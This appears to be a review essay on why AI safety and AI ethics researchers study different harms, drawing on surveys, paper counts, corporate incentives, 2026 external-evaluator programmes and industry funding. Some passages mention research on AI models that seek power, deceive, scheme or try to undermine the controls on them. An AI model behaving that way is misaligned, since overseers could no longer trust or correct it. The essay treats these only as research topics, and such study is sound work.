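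Prizes let a funder choose which questions researchers work on. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI (Beckstead, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). Entrants were free to disagree with the fund, but a researcher studying how landlords use AI to screen tenants would have had little to submit. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead wrote that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes, and suggested that people enter a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

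Safety researchers may also have good reasons for developing their own standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI researchers have to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that it won't do something, even if an attacker or the system itself tries to get around the test. A good average score is weak evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster. But the field doesn't yet seem to meet this stricter standard. In Navaie's pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample was tiny and had a single reader, and Navaie did not check whether AI ethics does any better.

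The fieldwork also leaves out AI ethics. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only the safety community, and according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, hardly anyone has studied AI ethics in this way. Ethics researchers also have founding texts, favourite datasets and meetings where newcomers learn what matters. Without a comparable study, we can't tell whether the safety community is unusually closed or just the one sociologists have studied.

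### The argument over ideology

Gebru and Torres (2024) make a much harsher argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, whose acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements variously hope to improve human beings through technology, spread life into space, reason more accurately, or do as much good as possible for present and future people. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task, and that they descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racist and ableist attitudes have survived within the AGI movement, and that its members build systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps them evade accountability.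 They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because developers can work out safety procedures for those.

The paper's main target is the pursuit of AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. The argument may also explain why some safety researchers emphasize the harms they do. A longtermist who gives great weight to the huge number of people who might live in the future will think that even a small chance of extinction outweighs most present injustices. Such a person would say they study the largest harm, but critics would attribute that judgment to ideology.

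Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, objected that Gebru and Torres treat seven movements with very different philosophies as one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who cite the TESCREAL paper as an example of radical confrontation, warn more generally against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, offers some support for this warning. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and found the field divided on many important questions. The sample is too small to show how common these disagreements are.

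Using the history as an objection to safety research itself also has two problems. First, the origins of a belief do not settle whether it is true, and a real risk of extinction would matter regardless of who first worried about it. Second, Roytburg and Miller point out that people in both communities supported the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, which makes it difficult to see safety purely as a cover for building AGI. Gebru and Torres could answer that some people who worry about extinction, like the imagined student in Ahmed and colleagues' introduction, still work for companies that are trying to build AGI.

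Ideology probably explains the field's founders better than its recent growth, which came mostly from people with no visible tie to the established community.

### What researchers say about harms and methods

If values or beliefs about risk explained the split, researchers from different disciplines should disagree about which harms are serious. Bo and colleagues tested this in their survey of 93 people. Mainly technical researchers made up 32 of the respondents, 26 studied AI together with its social setting ("sociotechnical" research), 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions such as ethics. Respondents rated four scenarios, including loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction, on how soon the harm might occur and how great the risk was, considering both likelihood and severity.

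The disciplines largely agreed about the risks. On average, respondents considered biased decisions and extinction the greater risks, and skill loss and biased decisions the more immediate ones. Neither technical nor sociotechnical researchers dismissed biased decisions or extinction. The only clear difference was that governance researchers thought the harms were more immediate than other researchers did.

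The two groups differed more over how to study the harms. Respondents rated the usefulness of research with people, such as testing a safeguard on users, and of research without them, such as building an automated benchmark. For serious, present harms, sociotechnical researchers rated research with people 0.74 points higher. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, 0.38 points weaker for less serious harms and 0.33 points weaker for future ones. When these estimates are added together, technical researchers still favoured research with people by about 0.4 points for a serious, present harm, but slightly preferred research without them for a less serious, future one.

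Bo and colleagues also asked what had stopped people from doing research with human participants, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and difficulty finding participants (1.8). None of these differed significantly between disciplines, but two other obstacles did. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods 1.9 and a preference for existing data 1.7, while sociotechnical researchers rated them 0.87 and 0.71. Technical researchers thus seem to face a disciplinary norm in addition to the shortages of time, money and participants that affect both groups.

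The interviews include an estimate of $300,000 for one study, compared with under $1,000 for a computational paper. That study involved neuroscience, so the usual gap in cost is probably smaller. One interviewee said that fieldwork can take ten times as long as other research and still cover fewer people.

Some interviewees described direct discouragement. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects, and two others said that their institutions or leaders saw little value in empirical work. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". However, survey respondents gave career impact an average of only 0.93, so such pressure may be severe for a few people but uncommon. The preference can also change, and one interviewee who reviews grant proposals had seen funders become more open to sociotechnical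 work.

Bo and colleagues recruited participants mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two communities together. People who attend it have probably already accepted that both present and future harms deserve attention, so the agreement about risk may not hold for the whole field. The groups were also small, so the survey could easily have missed moderate differences in how they saw the risks. The disagreement about methods is more convincing, because it appeared even in a group unusually open to other disciplines. Bo and colleagues think the true gap in views on methods is larger, since people who distrust research with human participants were less likely to take part.

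### Whether separation came first

The two fields separated at first mostly because they had different agendas. They began with different fears, and people who shared a fear sought each other out. The separation may since have helped keep those agendas apart, as students now join communities that already have their own supervisors, reading lists and ideas of a good paper. Ahmed and colleagues' fieldwork and the interviews make this plausible. Roytburg and Miller's network study can't confirm it, because they combined six years of papers into one network and did not examine whether researchers changed their topics after they started working with someone from the other field.

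Even a study that followed researchers over time would have to account for selection, because a safety researcher who has become interested in discrimination may look for a co-author in ethics because of that interest. The best evidence would come from events that bring people together for unrelated reasons, such as a university moving two laboratories into one building or a company merging its ethics and safety teams. If the people involved then began studying the harms the other group studies more often than similar researchers elsewhere did, separation would be part of the reason the two communities emphasize different harms.

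There is stronger evidence that disciplinary norms shape researchers' methods than that they shape which harms researchers choose to study. Even for methods, the effect of these norms is hard to isolate, because technical and sociotechnical researchers often differ in their employers and funders as well as their training. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not analyze funding, but they acknowledge that it may be one of the main reasons for hostility between the fields.

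Still, a preference for certain methods can determine which harms get studied. To find out whether office workers lose a skill after a year of relying on a chatbot, someone has to test them repeatedly, and no benchmark can replace that. Respondents in every discipline saw skill loss as one of the more immediate harms. But many technical researchers are unsure how to run such a study, and the sociotechnical researchers with the skills to run one say they lack the time and money.

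## Research by companies compared with research by universities

A researcher's employer, as well as their training, may influence which harms they study. One way to test this is to compare papers by company staff with papers by academics on the same technology and see whether they cover different harms. Such comparisons suggest that research on bias in generative AI now comes mainly from universities. But academics write almost as little as company staff about what AI products do in everyday use.

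### What the comparison can show

Company and university research could differ because researchers choose where to work. Someone who wants to study discrimination in hiring may choose a university job for that reason. Companies can also study a harm without publishing the results. Even if the two groups' research is similar, companies may still have influenced the academics, who build on company models and sometimes take company grants or hope for company jobs.

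Many papers have authors from both companies and universities. Fractional authorship divides credit for each paper among its authors' employers. Suppose two people at OpenAI, two at Stanford and one at a hospital write a paper that receives 100 citations. OpenAI and Stanford each get credit for 0.4 of a paper and 40 citations. The hospital's share isn't counted if the study doesn't include hospitals. This method avoids counting the paper twice, but it gives the person who chose the research question no more credit than a colleague who ran one experiment.

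### Safety and bias research on generative AI

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, a broad class that includes bias, privacy and policy. The language model assigned each of the 1,178 papers to one of eight categories.

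After adjustment for authorship, about one in six company papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with one in eight university papers. Within that subject, company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and both topics grew quickly. Strauss and colleagues write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers."

"Only" is probably too strong. Their charts omit figures for institutions with fewer than ten papers in a category, so readers can't tell how little the companies published. Each paper also had just one label. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be shaped before release, and a classifier could easily label such work as alignment. But a paper on a model's character doesn't replace one on whether a hospital's software refers fewer black patients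 to specialists, so relabeling would not explain the whole shift.

Company papers also attract far more citations. The five companies' 1,527 papers (after the adjustment) averaged 78 citations each, while the universities' 3,578 papers averaged 22. OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278. If academics take their questions from highly cited papers, companies help decide what universities study, and a comparison of the two groups will understate the companies' influence.

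### High-risk uses and harms

Strauss and colleagues were mainly interested in post-deployment research, which studies AI systems in real use rather than testing models before release. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas where they thought products could do serious harm. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' papers on generative AI) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities'). The table gives each group's count for each area, adjusted for authorship, and the area's share of all the group's papers.

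| Area | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
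| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The gap between companies and universities in research on these risks is small, although Strauss and colleagues say that companies "severely neglect" them. If company staff had written about these areas as often as academics did, they would have produced about 93 papers instead of 67. Working for a company can't explain most of the neglect, because 94% of university papers left out the same areas. A low percentage also doesn't establish neglect by itself, since many papers on generative AI are about making it work better.

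Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap, as the remaining areas make up about 3% of papers in both groups. Three of the six universities have medical schools, which may explain part of the difference in medicine, because their computer scientists can find clinicians to work with more easily than a software company can. Company staff published on accuracy at twice the academic rate. This fits a commercial motive, because paying customers notice when a chatbot invents facts.

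The keywords missed some relevant papers. The medical list consisted of variants of "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so an abstract about chatbots giving patients bad advice would count only if it used one of those terms. The behavioural list included "addictive" and "persuasive" but no word for loneliness, companionship or emotional dependence. Strauss and colleagues report that no paper covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, but their search would have missed many such papers.

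The search also returned papers that have little to do with harm. Any abstract with the word "financial" counted towards finance, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The behavioural list included "reward hacking", which is mostly a problem in training. Such errors probably affect both groups, so they cast more doubt on the two percentages than on the gap between them.

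Two other choices may have made the companies look worse. The study left out system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, which often describe tests for risks such as persuasion. It also didn't collect papers from Meta's website. However, a rough check supports the conclusion that companies and universities are similar. Two language models estimated that only 15–35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with systems in use, with little difference between the two groups.

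### Comparisons across machine learning

Two studies of earlier periods covered more companies and reached different conclusions. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three large conferences between 2015 and 2019 for terms linked to social impact, such as "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "AI safety". They classed a paper as industry if it listed a company and no university, and as academic if it listed no company. The share of papers with such a term differed by only 3.1 percentage points between the groups, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to six points. They concluded that universities had no ethical "superiority" over companies.

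A paper could match this search very easily. The search covered bibliographies, so a paper could count because of one title in its references. It also matched parts of words, so "transpar" would pick up a paper on how computer vision handles transparent glass.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) examined the main subjects of papers and found that only 34.5% of the 519 companies that published AI research had published any on "responsible AI", the critical study of AI's ethical and social aspects. Output was generally low, except at IBM, Google and Microsoft. The 391 abstracts from companies alone covered a narrower range of topics than the 10,408 from universities alone.

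Both results call for some caution. A company that has published only two AI papers is unlikely to have written one on ethics, regardless of its managers' priorities, so counting companies makes average engagement look low. A set of 391 abstracts will also usually contain fewer rare topics than a set of 10,408. The data end in 2022, before companies had a large new set of chatbot products whose risks they needed to consider.

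Both studies may be right, because company researchers could mention fairness or privacy as often as academics do but make it their main subject less often. That would fit the gap Blodgett and colleagues found between motives and measurements in papers on language technology.

Hagendorff and Meding also found that companies were ahead on new technical topics. When they searched for the increasingly fashionable terms "adversarial" and "reinforcement", university papers lagged about two years behind company papers. Companies may set trends that academics follow, or they may hire academics already working on the next popular topic. Hagendorff and Meding raise the same doubt about citations, since a company that recruits successful academics will look influential even if it doesn't change their work.

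### Commercial incentives

Strauss and colleagues propose two causes for the companies' priorities: commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk. They argue that companies have commercial reasons not to publicise problems that could put off customers or invite regulation. They point to lawsuits over Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers, and to nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers. The companies published very little on these harms.

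In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into 11 approaches and examined companies' incentives for each, asking how it could affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

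| Approach | Papers | Incentive for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff; may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows sales for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators and the public |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since it could make AI agents less capable |
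| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more dependable |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Weak, since any benefit is distant |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Could also help with privacy law |
| Building small misaligned models to study | 1 | Weak, since it could alarm the public or create liability |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed, since it is hard to say who is to blame for a failure |
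| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Weak, apart from allowing wider use |

The largest category fits the commercial explanation well. Researchers first developed training from human feedback as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots far more pleasant to use. Concern about liability might also discourage a company from looking for some problems. If its own researchers show that a product could be dangerous, a court may later find it easier to call the company negligent.

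Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well, since its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its particular history and values. They also judged the incentives themselves, so the match between incentives and paper counts is not an independent test. They predicted that companies would do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and removing dangerous knowledge, but did not expect incentives to shift much towards safety by design, interacting systems or small misaligned models. A new count of papers could test these predictions.

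Their study can't show whether companies neglect the users of their products, because they deliberately left out research on systems already in use. They also had no university papers for comparison and could not count unpublished work, which may be common in some categories. A company might withhold a study of robustness, for example, to avoid helping attackers. Competition is another reason for secrecy. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be keeping research from its rivals.

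Interviews with company staff suggest that bad publicity affects which harms get resources. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in 2023. All 16 named publicity, especially the fear of bad press, as a major reason for companies to invest in responsible AI. One, at a large manufacturer, said that fairness and privacy were so well known that work on them got "lots of great traction", while accountability, transparency and effects on labour were "a little murkier". Companies that respond to bad press will therefore put more effort into harms that are already well known.

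Publicity can also make companies secretive. An interviewee from a social media company said the company worked on responsible AI but was too scared of criticism to talk about it. Another worried that even a weak lawsuit could bring embarrassing documents to light. So companies may test their products for bias more than they publish about it, and leave the public research to universities. But Wang and colleagues asked about business practice, not research papers, and many of their interviewees worked in sectors like finance and entertainment. Their evidence is more useful for understanding how companies think than for explaining the output of the five companies in Strauss and colleagues' study.

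### Beliefs about existential risk

Commercial incentives don't explain why academic research has similar gaps, but a belief shared by company and university researchers could. Strauss and colleagues propose this as the other cause. They trace research on alignment and evaluation to the ideas of writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who believe the danger comes from the model itself, not from how a business sells it. They say these ideas spread through the companies and later reached universities through centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Stanford HAI.

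The companies' history gives this some support, since Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied. But neither study measured what the researchers believed. Stanford HAI is also an odd example, because its yearly index tracks fairness and privacy as well as safety. And belief in existential risk would often lead to the same research as the profit motive. For example, a researcher who fears an AI takeover and a manager who wants a more obedient chatbot would both fund work on human feedback.

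Comparing companies could separate the two explanations. Microsoft and Meta also sell or give away AI models but were not founded out of concern about extinction. If belief matters, their researchers should put less emphasis on alignment than Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, and more on harms in everyday use. The 4% figure combines all five companies, so it can't show whether they do. Even a breakdown by company would rest on small numbers, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each had only 62 to 64 papers after the adjustment for authorship.

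### Data that only companies have

A simpler reason academics write little about AI products in use is that they can't see them being used. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies don't share records of conversations, reports of safety incidents, data used to adjust models, or the results of internal tests. Academics mostly depend on incidents reported in the press and on the few public collections of conversations, which may be out of date or come from unusual users.

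Companies have begun to publish some findings from their own records. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that summarises what people do with its chatbot without exposing individual conversations, and it publishes an Economic Index on how people use the chatbot for work. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's app but not businesses that connect their own software to the model. Strauss and colleagues' own data end just as OpenAI began to publish more research based on its records. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released studies of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing, which included an analysis of real conversations and a four-week experiment on about 1,000 people. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. That September, OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors published an analysis of what people use ChatGPT for.

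The wellbeing studies are evidence that companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. The link between chatbot use and loneliness doesn't show that the chatbot caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Outsiders can't settle the question by repeating the analysis on the same conversations. The company also decides what to study in its data, so we can't tell from one published study what else it could have examined.

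Lack of data can't explain the whole pattern either. If it were the main obstacle, company staff would publish far more than academics on subjects like persuasion, because they have access to the conversations. But in Strauss and colleagues' count, behavioural topics made up 0.4% of each group's papers. Strauss and colleagues argue that academics lack the data while companies lack the motive to publish, but it would be something of a coincidence for two separate obstacles to produce such similar shares. Tractability and disciplinary norms could explain the similarity more simply, since many people in both groups trained in the same computer science departments and learned to prefer benchmarks to messy records of human behaviour.

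Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers and auditors structured access to records of real use, with legal protection for participants. Such access would also be a good test of the explanations. If academics with the data started to publish on persuasion and dependence, the obstacle was probably missing data, but if they used it to build more benchmarks, it was more likely their training.

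### Access for outside evaluators in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much more access, but not academics studying users. Before that, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

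Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said it could not make all its safety information public, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could require them to remove certain sensitive details.

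Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the conclusions for themselves.

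OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The terms of the assessments vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

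Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September.

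The subjects of these assessments matter as much as the level of access. METR's report was about the speed of AI research, and Apollo Research and Transluce are looking for signs of misalignment. None of these projects is mainly about users' wellbeing, jobs or unequal treatment, although Transluce's work on manipulation comes close. If access to data leads to more research, these arrangements will add to research on harms that safety researchers already emphasize and do little for research on products in everyday use.

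A later rise in papers on misalignment would still be hard to attribute to the new access, because the companies chose evaluators that already worked on the problems they are now assessing. Apollo Research, for instance, had previously tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming. To find out whether missing data holds back research on users, a company would have to offer psychologists or labour economists the kind of access that METR now has.

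## Studies of industry money in academic research

Academics can depend on technology companies for grants, fellowships, summer jobs and data, and such ties are common among those who study the harms of AI. It is much less clear whether the ties affect which harms they study, because most of the research counts ties without looking at topics. The closest thing to a test comes from research on social media, where papers with company ties are unusually common in work on users who share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the platforms themselves. This pattern can't show whether the money caused the difference.

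### Computer science professors at four universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The researchers searched the professors' websites for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020. The websites of 33 of these 49 gave enough information about funding, and 19 of the 33 (58%) had received money directly from one of the companies. When the researchers also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

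Later critics of industry have relied on these results. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites them to support its claim that a "large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments have taken company money. This is an exaggeration, because one of the four universities is Canadian, 58% is a modest majority, and Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of a third of the ethics authors.

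Their tables also allow a comparison with other professors. The last two columns show how much the missing information matters.

| Group | Company money | None | Unknown | Share of known | Share if unknowns had none | Share if unknowns all had some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| AI faculty | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| Ethics authors | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% | 71% |

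Ethics authors were no more likely than AI faculty in general to have company money. If all the ethics authors are also AI faculty, then 29 of the remaining 50 AI faculty had company money, which is again 58%. The share was lower among computer scientists outside AI, at 29 of 66, or 44%. Companies seem to have funded AI researchers of all kinds, without favoring those who write about ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI faculty because they suspected that companies' general interest in AI might be a confounder, and their figures support this.

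The broader measure does show a gap. Among those whose history is known, 97% of ethics authors and 88% of AI faculty have financial ties. But only one of those ethics authors has no tie, and if three of the 16 with unknown histories were also found to have none, the 97% would fall to 89%.

None of these percentages measures an effect on research topics. A professor counted as funded if the money came at any point in their career, so a grant could have arrived years after the ethics paper or paid for unrelated work such as computer graphics. A professor counted as an ethics author with only one ethics paper in five years. Most importantly, the researchers did not record what the ethics papers were about. To find an effect, they would have had to compare the harms that the 19 funded authors studied with those that the 14 unfunded authors studied. The broader measure left only one author to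 compare with the rest, which is too few.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence people without anyone intending it, through repeated contact with a funder's view of what ethics is and how to fix ethical problems. This is plausible, but when nearly everyone has ties to industry, such an influence would be very hard to detect, and the claim is hard to refute. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the four universities they studied are all elite institutions, where company money is concentrated, so the figures don't describe academics elsewhere.

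### The comparison with tobacco

The name "Grey Hoodie" alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris looked for scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco and technology industries. In 1954, after a widely read magazine article linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies published a statement in over 400 newspapers promising to help protect public health. They then set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million on work that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The companies' lawyers often chose the projects, turning down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looking for projects that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

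Technology companies likewise began to fund ethics research as public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. Abdalla and Abdalla's examples include a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon sponsored jointly with the US National Science Foundation. But the timing is weak evidence of a bad motive, because a company that sincerely wanted to fix its problems would probably also start after people complained.

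Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the comparison is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and a death from lung cancer is easier to demonstrate than damage to democracy from a recommendation algorithm. No litigation has brought out the companies' internal documents either, so the researchers explicitly do not claim that the companies are trying to influence academia. They chose tobacco partly for its effect on readers, which may be good teaching but adds no evidence about AI. Computer scientists who saw early drafts were defensive and thought peer review was enough protection, and the reminder of tobacco made them more willing to consider the argument.

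*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that we can examine how the tobacco industry influenced science only because millions of pages of its internal documents became public. An outsider in 1970, who had no access to them, would have seen a generous research council and many respectable papers about cancer.

### Sponsors and research agendas in health

Health researchers have much more evidence about sponsors' influence than AI researchers do. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises a scoping review, led by Alice Fabbri, of 36 studies on how companies influence what scientists study. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that companies favour research on things they can sell. Medical companies tend to fund work on drugs and devices, and food companies fund more work on single nutrients, which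 they can add to products, than on whole diets. Seven analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries and found deliberate plans to promote research that supported the companies' policy positions and protected them in court. In the other ten, researchers described their own experience, and those with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses.

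Lisa Bero, one of Fabbri's co-authors, gives several examples in a talk included in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies funded a Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects dealt with questions like whether carpets give off harmful gases and whether office plants improve the air, and none focused on second-hand smoke. A smaller set of projects without peer review did focus on it, and their results appeared in court cases. In another of Bero's examples, gambling companies tend to fund research on the psychology and genes of problem gamblers, which locates the problem in the customer rather than the product.

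Research funded by food companies shows a similar pattern. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the projects in one study of food-industry funding were about lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% were about highly processed food. But only two sponsors, Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars, had disclosed enough detail for that analysis, so the figures may not describe the industry as a whole.

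Like most research on AI, the 19 comparisons of topics can't show whether funding changed what researchers studied. Coca-Cola, for example, might well choose to fund a nutritionist who already studied exercise. The document studies are stronger because they record what the sponsors wanted, but they don't prove that the sponsors succeeded in changing the field.

Researchers' own accounts are limited evidence of industry influence. Those in Fabbri's review disagreed about whether industry should have a role in setting agendas, and their views tended to correlate with whether they accepted industry money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that people in surveys and interviews may be unaware of outside influences on their work. It also reports disagreement about the size of the problem, since some studies of university-industry partnerships found that academic agendas had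 not shifted much.

### Social media research

The gambling example suggests that if technology companies steer research away from their products, academics with ties to them will write more about what users do wrong and less about how the products work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked for this pattern. Cailin O'Connor, one of its authors, had also co-written the earlier analysis of how accurate, company-funded research can distract from a harm.

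The researchers collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. To find links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, they searched an open database of publications and the companies' award announcements. They counted funding, papers written with company staff, and jobs as links, and confirmed every funding and employment link from a second source. They classed a paper as tied to industry if at least one author had a link recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, which go back three to five years.

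By this definition, 49% of the papers had a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the article. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the rules covered. The true figures are probably higher. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of academic editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

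Half the papers had an industry tie, but only 21% of the authors did, because a paper counted as having a tie if at least one of its authors had one. Long relationships were even rarer. The researchers added up the years in which each author had received money from a company or worked with its staff, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total.

To compare topics, the researchers grouped papers that cited many of the same works, which produced five clusters. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each cluster would have had one. That was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. Ties were more common than expected in the cluster on sharing misinformation, which included many experiments on why people share false headlines. They were scarce in the cluster on "platform dynamics", where research is more likely to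 reveal harm from the platform itself. The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers, but its papers were cited about half as often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that company support may have increased the number of papers on a subject that other scientists found less interesting.

This is better evidence than a count of funded professors because it compares people who publish on the same technology in the same few journals. The difference is in the direction the theory of distraction predicts, but there are several reasons for caution.

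A paper with ten authors is more likely to include someone with an industry tie than a paper with two, so a subject that attracts large teams will look more connected to industry even if its individual authors are no more likely to have ties. A few well-connected laboratories could also account for much of the pattern, and grouping papers by their references tends to put colleagues in the same cluster. The 295 papers may therefore amount to far fewer independent observations.

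The words that distinguished the abstracts labeled "platform dynamics" were about the structure and dynamics of networks, so some of these papers may describe how information spreads without examining any decision the company made about its product.

Access to data is another possible explanation. Only 1% of the authors had ties to X, formerly Twitter, which let researchers use its data for free until 2023. Researchers who used this data to study networks did not need ties to a company to get it. If many of the papers on platform dynamics used such data, their authors could lack ties for reasons unrelated to what they might find.

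Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't separate influence from selection. Meta may have changed what some psychologists studied, or it may have funded psychologists who were already interested in why people believe false headlines. The researchers' own ties to industry also show how hard it is to stay independent. Google and Meta paid for accommodation when two of the researchers attended conferences, and the centre where those two work has received money from Microsoft.

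### What carries over to AI

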